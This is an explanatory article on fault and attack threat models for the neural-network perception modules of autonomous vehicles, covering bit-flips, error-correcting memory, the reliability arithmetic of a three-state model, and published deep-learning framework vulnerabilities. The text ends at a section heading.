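# Threat model for machine-learning components in autonomous vehicles: memory corruption, bit-flips and the healthy, compromised and non-operational states

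## What does a driverless car's perception software consist of, and what can fail beneath the model?

Autonomous vehicles use neural networks to detect other road users, traffic signs and lanes. These networks are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network on example images, then install the trained network on a computer in the car. Even a well-trained network can fail because of faults in that computer or its other software. Radiation can change a weight in memory, and an attacker who finds a programming mistake in the software may be able to crash the network or overwrite its data.

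Researchers at the University of Tsukuba in Japan and the University of Luxembourg combined both dangers in one threat model. Mendonça, Machida and Völp (2023) set out an early version in *Enhancing the Reliability of Perception Systems using N-version Programming and Rejuvenation*, and two papers with Qiang Wen as first author extended it in 2024 and 2025. Their unit of analysis is the perception module, which consists of one neural network and the software that runs it. At any moment a module is healthy, compromised but still producing output, or non-operational.

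### One camera frame through the car

Most current driving software divides the work among modules with separate tasks, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026). *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual order as sensing, localisation, perception, planning and control.

*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a production car computer from Sony Honda Mobility and Honda. Its cameras deliver a frame every 33 milliseconds, and a new processing cycle starts every 100 milliseconds. In a typical system, software or dedicated circuits first decode the sensor's raw readings into a colour image, resize it and rescale the pixel values to the range used in training. The trained network then processes the image, a step called inference. A graphics processor (GPU) usually runs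 the network because it can perform many multiplications at once; the Sony Honda computer uses a neural processing unit, a section of the chip built for the same arithmetic. One part of its network extracts features from each camera image, and another merges them with lidar and radar data into a view of the scene from above.

The output describes the objects around the car, with their types and positions, as well as the lanes and free space. Ordinary processor code tracks the objects from frame to frame and passes them to the planning software, which computes a trajectory, here 50 points covering the next five seconds. Control software turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking commands. The chain has a budget of 350 milliseconds from camera shutter to finished plan and takes 296 on average, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about eight metres.

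Apollo, the open-source driving software that Baidu maintains and uses in robotaxis, has much the same chain, with a separate module that predicts where each obstacle will move over the next eight seconds. Lucchetti, Graczyk and Völp (2023) examined Apollo in *Toward resilient autonomous driving* and concluded that every module is a single point of failure. A wrong result from one module, or its failure to deliver data on time, is enough to disturb the commands that reach the wheels.

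The Sony Honda car adds an end-to-end path to this modular chain. In that path, a network computes a trajectory directly from the merged sensor features, without first producing a list of objects. In normal driving the car follows the end-to-end trajectory and uses the modular output as a check on route and traffic rules. Both paths begin in the same perception network, so corrupted weights in the shared part could affect both. However, a safeguard that compares lists of detected objects would cover only the modular path.

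### The software layers and their place in memory

The model is a file that contains the network's weights and a description of its layers. A deep-learning framework, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or Caffe, loads the network and executes it. The framework depends on libraries by other developers. For example, OpenCV reads and resizes images, NumPy handles arrays of numbers, and Protocol Buffers decodes a file format in which many models are stored. The framework uses NVIDIA's CUDA and cuDNN to carry out the calculations on the GPU, and a slide by the System Dependability Lab (2025) at Tsukuba places these two at the bottom of the stack. A mistake in any of this software, including the parts that weren't written with cars in mind, can affect the network's output.

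The software that runs a network in the car can differ from the framework that trained it. NVIDIA's TensorRT, for example, converts a trained network into an "engine" optimised for one type of GPU. A parser reads the model file. According to NVIDIA's *TensorRT's Capabilities*, a builder times alternative algorithms to find the fastest. Only the last stage has to run in the car. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* describes this stage, in which a runtime loads the finished engine into the driving application and executes it on the GPU. A flaw in PyTorch therefore does not automatically exist in a car whose network came from PyTorch.

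While the network runs, memory holds three kinds of content that matter here:

- **Weights.** The software loads them at start-up and reads them again for every frame without changing them. In Apollo the large weight matrices take so long to load into GPU memory that Lucchetti and colleagues report start-up times of up to four seconds.
- **Activations**, the intermediate values that each layer computes for the next. They are short-lived. An older edition of NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* describes how the software reuses one block of memory for activations that it does not need at the same time.
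- **Code and bookkeeping** of the framework and libraries, such as the sizes of buffers and the addresses of data and functions. Corruption here can stop the program or send it to the wrong instructions.

Where these contents are stored depends on the chip. A separate graphics card has its own memory, whereas the integrated GPU on NVIDIA's Tegra chips shares main memory (DRAM) with the central processor, as NVIDIA's *CUDA for Tegra* explains. In the Sony Honda computer, each of the two main chips has 24 gigabytes shared by the central processor and the neural processing unit. The operating system and the hardware restrict which addresses each program may use, so sharing memory does not by itself let one program overwrite another's data, but these restrictions do not stop radiation from altering it.

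### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

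Suppose a particle strikes a memory chip and flips one bit of a weight. The strike is the fault, and the wrong weight is the error. If the network then misses a pedestrian it would otherwise have detected, the perception module has failed, and that failure is a fault for the planning module. Many errors never reach the output, for instance because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it.

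In a content failure, the output is incorrect; in a timing failure, it arrives too early or too late; and in a halt, it stops arriving. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) uses "error" and "failure" more loosely. In that paper, errors make a module compromised and failures stop it. Under the standard definitions, a compromised module that reports an empty road where a cyclist is riding has already failed.

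Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent hardware fault is a physical defect, such as a bit stuck at 1. A transient fault is a temporary disturbance that may flip a bit but doesn't damage the circuit. Engineers call the flipped bit a soft error, and writing the correct value back repairs it.

A wrong value can last long after the disturbance that caused it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that a flipped weight bit stays wrong because the software does not rewrite weights between frames. At ten cycles a second, one flip would enter 600 calculations in a minute. A flip in an activation normally disappears when the software reuses that memory. Reloading the module from a clean copy removes the bad weight but cannot repair a stuck bit. It also cannot remove a programming mistake,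 which Avižienis and colleagues class as a permanent fault. A restart clears any damage an attacker did through the mistake, but the attacker can use the same mistake again.

The faults described so far occur beneath the model, where the weights, intermediate values or code are no longer what the engineers installed. An adversarial image instead exploits patterns that the network learned in training. The attacker alters a picture or a real object, for example by putting stickers on a road sign, so that the network misreads it. The attack corrupts nothing in memory, and a freshly loaded copy of the network would make the same mistake. An image file can also cause a fault beneath the model if it is malformed and triggers a flaw in an image-reading library.

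### Silent errors, detected errors and error-correcting codes

In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues distinguish four outcomes of a hardware fault in a car's computer: harmless masking, a crash, a hang and silent data corruption, in which the system uses a wrong value and nothing reports an error. Monitoring software easily detects crashes and hangs. An error that the hardware detects but cannot repair is called a detected uncorrectable error. It usually stops the program, and practical driving systems include a fallback that keeps the car safe when this happens. Silent corruption is more dangerous because it triggers no fallback.

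Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with each group of data bits, called a word, which lets it correct or detect many errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. The common type, SECDED, corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two.

A small version of the code stores four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit word, with positions numbered 1 to 8. The check bit in position 1 makes the number of ones even across positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The check bit in position 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the check bit in position 4 does it for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. The bit in position 8 makes the number of ones in the whole word even. The data 1011 are therefore stored as 01100110.

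When the hardware reads the word, it repeats the checks. If the total is odd, it treats the error as a single flip and finds the position by adding the numbers of the failed checks. If the total is even but a check fails, two bits must have changed, and the hardware cannot locate them.

| Flipped positions | Word as read | Failed checks | Number of ones | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 01101110 | 1 and 4 | odd | 1 + 4 = 5, so position 5 flips back; data 1011, correct |
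| 5 and 6 | 01101010 | 1 and 2 | even | detected uncorrectable error |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 01001100 | 1 | odd | position 1 flips by mistake; data 0110, wrong |

When three bits flip, the hardware reports a successful repair but delivers wrong data. But real memory often protects 64 data bits with eight check bits, which lets the hardware recognise some triple flips as uncorrectable. A triple flip can produce 128 different check patterns, and only 72 of them match a single flip.

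Researchers make different assumptions about how many faults get past ECC. Jha and colleagues assume that main memory and caches are protected, and study faults in the processor's registers and arithmetic circuits. Zhao and colleagues study weights in main memory and flip two bits, reasoning that ECC cannot correct double flips. However, ECC still detects two flips within one word, and it would correct two flips in separate words. Double flips therefore corrupt weights silently only if the memory has no working ECC or the system continues after the warning. With working ECC, random damage to stored weights should mostly be corrected or reported, and the remaining silent corruption should come from processor faults and from rarer patterns of three or more flips.

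ECC does not protect against software flaws, because when a program writes a wrong value into memory, the hardware computes check bits that match the wrong value.

### What the threat model assumes

A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, capabilities and points of entry, and which parts of the system the analyst trusts. Claims about a defence mean little without a threat model, because an attacker with unlimited access can defeat any defence.

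*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who aims to subvert a module's output while keeping the module responsive, because common monitors flag only modules that miss their deadlines. Mendonça and colleagues assume that attacks are continual and that an attacker compromises one module at a time, needing some time for each. The 2025 paper lists adversarial images, flaws in deep-learning frameworks, and Rowhammer, which flips memory bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. It leaves out attacks that steal the model or reconstruct its training data. The fault models in the three papers include these openings but do not explain how an attacker could reach them from outside the vehicle.

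Wen and colleagues assumed in 2024 that the sensors deliver correct data and that nothing outside the perception system fails or comes under attack. In their 2025 paper, they also trusted the voter, which combines the answers of several modules, and the mechanism that restarts those modules. They justified this by arguing that both parts are simple and that engineers could place them in a formally verified software layer or build them in hardware. This is plausible for the voter, which needs only a few lines of logic. Keeping the modules isolated from each other is harder because, as Lucchetti and colleagues note, the operating system that isolates them is itself a single point of failure.

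Research on dependable computing has long put accidents and attacks in one model. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion with a physical disturbance that "exploits" a lack of shielding, since in both cases something outside the system does harm through a weakness inside it. Some attacks are also carried out by physical means, such as their example of someone heating memory chips with a hairdryer to cause errors that break the software's security. A single model is also practical, because a voter can outvote a wrong answer whether radiation or an intruder produced it. The two causes can also combine. If an accident has already corrupted one of three modules, an attacker needs to corrupt only one more to break the healthy majority, and an analysis of attacks alone would miss this. The threat model of Lucchetti and colleagues allows for it by limiting the total number of components that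 fail within a given period, whatever the reason.

Mendonça and colleagues represent the move from healthy to compromised as a random event with a constant average rate, whether the cause is a fault or an attack. This suits radiation well enough, but it suits attacks less well, because an attacker can choose the module and wait for heavy traffic, and may use the same flaw again minutes after a restart. An attacker can also choose which bits to flip. Zhao and colleagues cite a count of more than 53 billion possible double bit-flips in one production driver-assistance network. Few of these noticeably affect the driving, and radiation would cause one of those few only by chance, but an attacker can search for them in advance.

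## What do "healthy", "compromised" and "non-operational" mean?

Mendonça and colleagues defined the three states in 2023. A healthy module (H) operates normally. A compromised module (C) still produces answers, but a fault or an attack has made them less accurate. A non-operational module (N) cannot carry out perception tasks at all. Wen and colleagues kept these definitions in 2024 and in their June 2025 paper, where they called the third state "non-functional".

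Wen and colleagues stated in 2024 that a healthy model still gives wrong answers as often as its ordinary accuracy implies. For the 2025 paper, they trained three networks to recognise German traffic signs. The healthy networks misread 6.3% of the test images on average, and this rose to 24.0% after the researchers corrupted one weight in each network. They write p for the error rate of a healthy module and p′ for that of a compromised one, and they require p′ to be larger than p. One wrong answer is therefore not enough to tell which state a module is in.

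The states describe a module's output without specifying its cause. Mendonça and colleagues use the term "Byzantine fault", from distributed computing research, for a fault in which a component may do anything, including send believable but false results.

The definitions are less clear about damage that doesn't change a module's output. If a particle flips a bit in a weight but the network's answers stay the same, its accuracy has not fallen, so the module is arguably still healthy by the 2023 definition. In 2025, however, Wen and colleagues described the move to the compromised state (C) as covering attacks and failures that leave a module responsive, "possibly with wrong outputs". On that reading, the module is compromised. The difference affects how most flips are classified. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) flipped single random bits in object-detection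 networks, which silently changed the number of false or missed detections in only 0.4% to 4.2% of images. The accuracy-based definition fits the calculations better, because they assume that every compromised module errs more often than a healthy one.

### How a module changes state

Mendonça and colleagues represented the model as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between circles. Each token is one module, and the circle it occupies is the module's current state. A three-module system starts with three tokens in the healthy circle. Wen and colleagues used the same design in 2025, with these moves:

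- H to C: an attack or fault degrades the module without stopping it.
- C to N: the compromised module stops responding.
- N to H: the system notices the silence and repairs the module.
- C to H, or H to H: a scheduled restart replaces a running module with a clean copy. The mechanism picks the module at random, so it sometimes restarts a healthy one. A module gives no answers while it restarts.

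The model has no direct transition from healthy (H) to non-operational (N), and a compromised module cannot recover without a restart or repair. In October 2025, the System Dependability Lab still described the sequence as gradual degradation from healthy through compromised to faulty.

The waiting times for the first three moves on the list follow an exponential distribution, so a module that has been healthy for an hour is no more likely to be compromised by an attack in the next minute than one that started a second ago. The researchers chose a mean of 1523 seconds for the move from H to C, which gives a healthy module a 3.9% chance of being compromised in the next minute and a 67% chance of staying healthy for ten minutes. They took that figure from *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), which models how perception errors lead to collisions and covers neither attacks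 nor bit-flips.

The assumption that the time to compromise is memoryless fits poorly with an attacker who can reuse an exploit. Wen and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to address space layout randomisation, which places a program's code and data at new, random addresses each time the program starts. The attacker has to adjust the exploit to the new layout, so the time to compromise cannot shrink to a small fixed value. This argument is reasonable for exploits that depend on an address. But an exploit that only crashes the program often needs no address, and neither does an image designed to fool the network.

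The papers differ more in their numbers than in their definitions:

| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules in the system | 4 or 6 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Mean time from H to C | 1523 s | none; states stay fixed during a run | 1523 s |
| Mean time from C to N | 3000 s | none | 1523 s |
| Mean time from N to H | 3 s | none | 0.5 s |
| Error rate in H (p) | 0.08 | not used | 0.0629 |
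| Error rate in C (p′) | 0.5 | not used | 0.2404 |

Mendonça and colleagues admitted that most of these values are hard to find in the literature and that they estimated some to demonstrate the method. They set p′ to 0.5, reasoning that a compromised module's answers become random. But a network that chooses among dozens of traffic signs would be wrong far more than half the time if it answered at random.

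### What the transitions take for granted

Besides the trusted voter and restart mechanism, the transitions depend on two parts of the system that get less attention.

The system needs a way to detect that a module has stopped. Wen and colleagues assumed in 2024 that the voter does this automatically, because it would otherwise wait indefinitely for an answer. In the 2025 model, a missing answer at the voter triggers the repair. Some component therefore has to keep a timer, and software does not always include one. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the driver software waited, with no time limit, for the chip that ran the network. If the chip had stalled, the researchers would have seen only that the work had stopped.

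The other is the clean copy used to restore the module. Mendonça and colleagues suggest reloading it from "a safe memory location", but this returns the module to H only if the copy stored there is sound. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, so the network learns the wrong behaviour before anyone installs it. Wen and colleagues name poisoning as a known threat to neural networks but do not include it among the causes in their own fault model. The three states could not represent it well, because every reload would restore the poisoned network.

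Wen and colleagues left out attacks that steal the model or reconstruct its training data because these work through different mechanisms, and the researchers expect voting and isolation between modules to hinder them to a limited extent. Such an attack would not change a module's state anyway, since a module that leaks its weights but answers as accurately as before is healthy by definition.

### Counting modules in each state

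Wen and colleagues write the state of a system of several modules as (h, c, n), the numbers of healthy, compromised and non-operational modules. The 2023 and 2025 papers use i, j and k for the same counts. A system of three modules has ten possible states, from (3,0,0) to (0,0,3), and a system of six has 28.

A successful attack takes a three-module system from (3,0,0) to (2,1,0). If the compromised module then stops responding, the state becomes (2,0,1), and a repair returns it to (3,0,0). If an attacker compromises a second module while the first is still compromised, the state becomes (1,2,0), and the healthy module is in the minority. The 2024 paper also uses this notation for cars with fewer modules, and describes a car with a single healthy module as (1,0,2), as if two other modules had failed.

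Reducing the system to three numbers keeps the mathematics manageable, but it treats all compromised modules alike. In the state (1,2,0), the two compromised modules could be making unrelated mistakes, or an attacker could have manipulated both to report the same non-existent truck, which is much worse for a system that decides by majority.

The Petri net also lets only one module at a time become compromised or fail. In 2023 this followed from the assumption that an attacker compromises modules one by one. In 2024 Wen and colleagues allowed errors or failures to hit all modules at the same time, but the 2025 Petri net has no transition for this. Simultaneous loss is plausible. Three different networks that run on the same framework share its bugs, so one exploit might take the system from (3,0,0), all healthy, to (0,3,0), all compromised. A crash of a shared operating system would take it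 to (0,0,3), all non-operational.

### Why an attacker would keep a module answering

A monitor can detect a missed deadline with only a clock, but to detect a wrong answer it needs an estimate of the right one, and the car runs the network because it has no better source. The attacker in the threat model therefore keeps the module responsive, and Wen and colleagues allow for this by letting a module remain in the compromised state (C).

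Memon and colleagues recorded this pattern without any attacker. They placed a small Linux computer in the proton beam of a cyclotron in Kraków while it classified pictures of animals and vehicles. Each block of 100 classifications drew from the same ten pictures, and the software reloaded the network and the circuit that ran it after each block. In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird.

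Nothing else looked unusual. The program still returned answers every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the operating system logged no related error, and the power readings were normal. A memory test just before the classifications had passed, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory. A watchdog, which raises an alarm when a program stops responding, would have missed all 39 errors. The researchers found them because they knew what each picture showed.

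The wrong answers continued for about 0.9 seconds, until the scheduled reload, and might have continued much longer without it. It is unclear whether the reload fixed the problem, because the next block failed to complete. The computer's main memory had no error correction, and the beam exposed it to far heavier radiation than a car would meet, so the experiment cannot be used to estimate how often this happens on the road. It does show that a network can keep producing answers on time when those answers are completely wrong, and that ordinary health checks can miss this.

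### How long a single module spends in each state

The simplest version of the model has one module, no voter and no scheduled restarts. The module goes round a fixed cycle from H to C to N and back to H. With the 2025 values, an average cycle lasts 1523 + 1523 + 0.5 = 3046.5 seconds, or about 51 minutes. The long-run share of time in each state is the average stay in that state divided by the length of the cycle:

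- H: 1523 / 3046.5 = 49.99%
- C: 1523 / 3046.5 = 49.99%
- N: 0.5 / 3046.5 = 0.02%

Expected reliability is the probability that the module gives a correct answer at a random moment. A healthy module does so with probability 1 − p, a compromised module with probability 1 − p′, and a non-operational module never does. Weighting these by the time in each state gives

0.49992 × (1 − 0.0629) + 0.49992 × (1 − 0.2404) = 0.848.

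Wen and colleagues report 0.848211 for this case, which the calculation reproduces when one uses their unrounded error rates. The remaining 0.152 breaks down as follows:

| State | Share of time | Wrong or missing answers while in this state | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 49.99% | 6.29% | 0.0314 |
| C | 49.99% | 24.04% | 0.1202 |
| N | 0.02% | 100% | 0.0002 |

About four fifths of the bad answers come from the compromised state, and nearly all the rest are ordinary mistakes by a healthy network. Non-operational periods contribute about a thousandth. The reliability of 0.848 applies to classifying images, so it does not mean that 15% of trips end in a crash.

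Because the repair is so quick, the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of time in H to time in C. If both average times were 1523 years instead of 1523 seconds, the module would still spend half its time compromised, and its long-run reliability would still be 0.848. In 2023 Mendonça and colleagues assumed that the move from C to N takes about twice as long as the move from H to C. With their times of 1523 and 3000 seconds and the 2025 error rates and repair time, reliability falls to 0.819. Wen and colleagues shortened the average times to 8 and 16 seconds for driving simulations of about 30 seconds. These transitions happen almost 200 times faster, but a single module's reliability would fall only a little further, to 0.802.

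The absolute times matter for a real trip because its length is limited. If the car loads a clean copy of the software whenever it starts, each trip begins in the healthy state (H). The same model then gives an average reliability of about 0.91 over the first ten minutes and about 0.88 over the first half-hour. If the mean time to compromise were several years, the module would almost always finish the trip healthy, with a reliability of 0.937. The 0.848 figure therefore applies to a module that has run for many hours without a planned restart, under frequent attacks or faults.

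On the same figures, an attacker gains more by compromising a module than by crashing it. A module stays in the compromised state (C) for 1523 seconds on average and gives about 18 more wrong answers per hundred than a healthy one, which produces as many extra errors as about 270 seconds of uninterrupted wrong output. Crashing the module stops its output for half a second, after which the repair returns it to the healthy state (H) and the attacker has to start again.

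### Crashes that skip the compromised state

Several causes in the threat model can stop a healthy module outright. Mendonça and colleagues include transient faults that completely stop a module, and Wen and colleagues include denial-of-service attacks and crashes from exhausted memory. None of these requires the module to give degraded answers first, yet in the Petri net every module passes through the compromised state (C) before reaching the non-operational state (N).

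Memon and colleagues observed seven stoppages in their proton tests. In one run, the program terminated after completing 19 blocks with no recorded wrong answers. This looks like a direct move from H to N, but the researchers could not rule out an ordinary software problem. They also stored only the winning category for each picture, so they would have missed smaller disturbances in the network's output. Their two episodes of wrong answers fit the Petri net better, because the next block failed after each one, but the record does not show whether the same fault caused both the wrong answers and the stoppage.

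The missing path makes the model underestimate the average reliability of one module. If half the events that now lead to the compromised state were immediate crashes, the module would spend only a third of its time compromised, and its reliability would rise from 0.848 to 0.878. This is because a crash leads to a repair within half a second, while a silent compromise lasts 25 minutes.

That improvement depends on the quick repair. In the proton tests, restarting the program was enough after two of the seven stoppages. Four others required rebooting or resetting the board, and the last ended only after the operators turned off the beam and cycled the power. A Linux boot took about a minute. If every repair in the single-module model took a minute, the share of time in N would rise from 0.02% to 1.9%, and reliability would fall to 0.832.

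An attacker can also repeat a crash. If the exploit works again one second after each recovery, a module that takes half a second to repair is unavailable a third of the time. Some of Apollo's modules need four seconds to start, and would be unavailable 80% of the time. The exponential waiting time of 1523 seconds almost entirely excludes such attacks, so the model is a poor guide to sustained denial of service.

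### Errors that pass, and errors that never become a crash

The model has only one kind of compromise, which lasts until the module restarts or crashes. This fits a flipped weight but not a flipped activation, because the module recovers from a flipped activation within a frame or so without a restart. At ten processing cycles a second, the model's compromised state (C) lasts 15,230 cycles on average, while a flipped activation affects one cycle.

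Fault-injection studies differ in how long they leave a fault in place. Qutub and colleagues removed each temporary fault after a single image, even when it was in a weight. Zhao and colleagues left corrupted weights in place from frame to frame, which is closer to what happens in a car. An error rate from the single-image method describes a brief disturbance, so multiplying it by 25 minutes in the compromised state would exaggerate the harm from activation flips. A model that included activation flips would need a transition from compromised back to healthy after about a tenth of a second.

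The move from C to N is doubtful for a different reason: some faults don't get worse over time. Mendonça and colleagues assume that a compromised module eventually stops if nobody restarts it. They have in mind continuing faults and attacks, and it is plausible that repeated damage to a program's bookkeeping will eventually crash it. But the software treats a single wrong weight like any other number, and the network multiplies the input by it in every frame without causing further damage.

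Most silent weight errors have no obvious route to the non-operational state (N). The exception is a flip that makes a value so large that the calculation produces infinity or an invalid result, which the software can detect and treat as a failure. Qutub and colleagues found this in at most about 0.1% of their weight injections.

In a system without scheduled restarts, a compromised module becomes healthy again only if it crashes and is repaired. If compromised modules never crashed, the single module would end up in C permanently, and its long-run reliability would be 1 − 0.2404 = 0.760. The assumption that they eventually crash therefore raises the calculated reliability of a system without scheduled restarts, which matters when comparing it with a system that has them.

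### Images that fool a healthy module

Adversarial images fit the scheme worst because they don't change the module itself. The module's error rate rises while an altered sign is in view and returns to normal once the car has passed, even without a restart.

The papers nevertheless treat these images as a way of putting a module in the compromised state (C). Mendonça and colleagues use them as their example of how an attacker compromises a module, and Wen and colleagues list them in 2025 beside bit-flips and framework flaws. But Wen and colleagues also write that restarts work against "certain types of faults and attacks", and give only bit-flips and framework flaws as examples. The Petri net model does not include this distinction, so a restart returns every compromised module to the healthy state, whatever the cause.

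A restart could help if it loaded a different network, which might read the sign correctly. Wen and colleagues suggest such a change of model or framework as a way to harden the system. The improvement would come from the second network having different weaknesses, and the restart would only install it. It would be clearer to treat an adversarial image as a property of the input and to reserve C for modules that have changed.

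### One error rate for very different compromises

Even the modules in C with real damage range from a network with one wrong weight to a program that an attacker controls completely, and the model gives them all the same p′. This value strongly affects the single module's reliability, which is 0.848 with a p′ of 0.2404. It would be 0.718 with the 0.5 from the 2023 paper, and 0.468 if every answer in C were wrong.

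An average error rate also describes a deliberate attack poorly. Radiation damages a network regardless of the traffic, so the resulting errors are spread over whatever the car encounters. An attacker who controls the program could leave nearly all outputs unchanged and make the module miss one pedestrian at one crossing. Over thousands of frames, p′ would be almost equal to p. Until that crossing, the module would produce the same outputs as a healthy one, so the accuracy-based definition would put it in H even though the attacker already controlled it.

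## What can an attacker do through a flaw in a deep-learning framework?

An attacker who finds a programming mistake in a deep-learning framework, or in a library that the framework uses, may be able to stop a perception module, make it less accurate or take control of it. In their 2024 paper, Wen and colleagues list four attacks that flaws in PyTorch, TensorFlow or Caffe could allow, and they repeat the list in 2025:

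- denial of service, in which the program crashes or hangs;
- a crash because the program has used up the available memory;
- wrong classifications, which the attacker causes by corrupting the classifier's memory;
- control-flow hijacking, in which the attacker makes the program execute instructions of the attacker's choosing and so gains remote control of the computer.

These three threats come from *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017), a short study from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 and two American universities. Denial of service includes crashes, endless loops and exhausted memory. In what the study calls evasion, an attacker gets an input misclassified, either by overwriting the result in memory or by hijacking the program so that it skips or reorders parts of the model. In a system compromise, the attacker hijacks the program to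 take control of the whole computer.

Wen and colleagues treat memory exhaustion as a separate item and mention hijacking only as a route to remote control, so their list has no clear place for an attacker who hijacks the program just to skip part of the network. A module attacked this way still produces outputs, so it would be in the compromised state (C). Researchers have since carried out this kind of attack on a GPU.

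### The 2017 survey

Xiao and colleagues examined Caffe 1.0, TensorFlow 1.2.1 and Torch7, the predecessor of PyTorch. These versions are about nine years old, so the results are history and do not describe the software that cars run now. The researchers first measured how much code a developer takes on by using each framework:

| Framework | Lines of code | Outside packages |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | more than 887,000 | 97 Python modules |
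| Torch | more than 590,000 | 48 Lua modules |
| Caffe | more than 127,000 | 137 linked libraries |

The package counts are not directly comparable, because the researchers counted linked libraries for Caffe and imported modules for the other two. Even so, a framework's size is a poor guide to its risk. Caffe, for example, had by far the least code of its own but relied on well over a hundred libraries, and a flaw in any of them could affect a program built on Caffe.

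Xiao and colleagues identified three places where an attacker could introduce malformed data, using a program that recognises handwritten digits as their example. The first is the input that the trained network classifies. The second is the training data, which an attacker can poison without any software flaw, though a flaw can make the poisoning harder to notice. The researchers found that a framework and an ordinary image viewer sometimes read the same file differently, so a person checking the training pictures might not see the images the network receives. The third is the model file, if developers download a network that someone else has trained. The study's examples all concern malformed inputs, and the researchers assumed that the program reads them from files or a computer network. They thought a directly connected camera would considerably reduce the risk but not remove it.

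They found dozens of flaws, of which 15 received CVE numbers. They list all 15 under supporting packages and none under a framework's own code. Eleven were in OpenCV, which reads images for Caffe and Torch. The other four were in NumPy, two other image libraries and an audio reader.

The table lists denial of service or a crash as the potential threat for 12 of the 15 flaws. Two others are heap overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory it reserved while running. The last is an integer overflow, in which a calculated number is too large for its storage space and becomes a wrong value. The table does not list misclassification. These labels may understate the danger, because a write to the wrong address often first shows up as a crash.

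The search method may partly explain why the flaws were concentrated in file readers. Xiao and colleagues relied especially on fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records crashes. Many fuzzers favour inputs that reach new parts of the code. This works well for an image reader, because an odd header sends it down a different path, but badly for a neural network, where almost every image passes through the same layers of calculation. The researchers pointed out this weakness, so the lack of CVEs in the frameworks' numerical code is only weak evidence that the code was sound.

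### A hang, a stray write and a remote shell

Xiao and colleagues illustrated each of their three threats with one flaw. For denial of service, they chose a flaw in a NumPy function that pads an array with extra values. When a program passed the function an empty array, its loop variable became negative and the loop never ended. They made sound files that triggered the flaw, and a TensorFlow sample program for classifying city noises hung when it read them.

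Xiao and colleagues' example of evasion was a flaw in OpenCV's reader for BMP images. The reader used the dimensions stated in the file to work out where to write the pixels, without checking that they were reasonable, so a malformed file could make it write outside the memory reserved for the image. Xiao and colleagues argued that an attacker could "potentially overwrite classification results" this way, but they did not report doing so. The fix added limits on width, height and total pixels.

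The argument also leaves out a timing problem. The program reads an image before the network classifies it, so the network's real result would normally overwrite a false one written while the program reads the image. To have a lasting effect, the attacker would have to change something the program keeps, such as the weights, the list of class names or the program's instructions.

The system compromise used another mistake in the same BMP reader. Some BMP files contain a table of the colours in the picture. OpenCV reserved space for 256 colours (1,024 bytes) but copied as many as the file declared, without checking the number, so an oversized table ran past the end of the space. The researchers used this overflow to write to memory addresses of their choice and take over a Caffe sample program that classifies images. This gave them a remote shell, a command line for running programs on the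 computer from elsewhere.

The study demonstrated a hang and a takeover, but offered only an argument that an attacker could cause misclassification. This is plausible, because someone who controls the program could also change its answers. However, the takeover does not show how easily an attacker could change the answers without taking over the program, or whether anyone would notice.

### Which state each attack leads to

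Under the definitions of the three states, the four attacks have these results:

| Attack | What the module does | State |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | crashes or hangs | N |
| Memory exhaustion | stops, perhaps after answering late for a while | N |
| Corrupting the classifier's memory | keeps answering, with more errors | C |
| Control-flow hijacking | whatever the attacker wants | C or N, possibly with control of the host computer |

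In the Petri net, denial of service and memory exhaustion have the same effect, because both stop the module from giving answers. But memory exhaustion can spread further. An endless loop mostly harms the program that contains it, whereas modules on the same computer often share memory, and one that uses it up can slow or stop the others. If nothing limited each module's share, a single attack could take a three-module system from (3,0,0) to (0,0,3). Exhaustion can also slow a module before stopping it. The three states do not include a module that is accurate but late, although a voter with a strict deadline would treat it as non-operational.

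An attacker who tries to corrupt a module's memory may crash it instead. A stray write can land on a weight, on the program's bookkeeping or on an address that the program may not use. In the last case, the operating system on an ordinary processor usually stops the program, which puts the module in the non-operational state (N). *CuFuzz* (2026), a study of testing methods for GPU programs, explains that accesses outside a program's assigned memory often go undetected on GPUs because the hardware lacks robust error reporting. A stray write is therefore more likely to leave a module running with damaged data on a GPU than on an ordinary processor.

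What an attacker can do also depends on the programming language. *LIMA* (Sen, Longoria and Liu, 2026) studied 60 published flaws in four programs that run language models on a user's own computer. An attacker could trigger 42% of them with a crafted model file, before the model answered any questions. In programs written in C or C++, malformed values in the file's header caused heap overflows, which can corrupt data or allow a takeover. The same header fields crashed programs written in Go instead, because Go checks memory accesses while the program runs.

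### Flaws that change an answer without a crash

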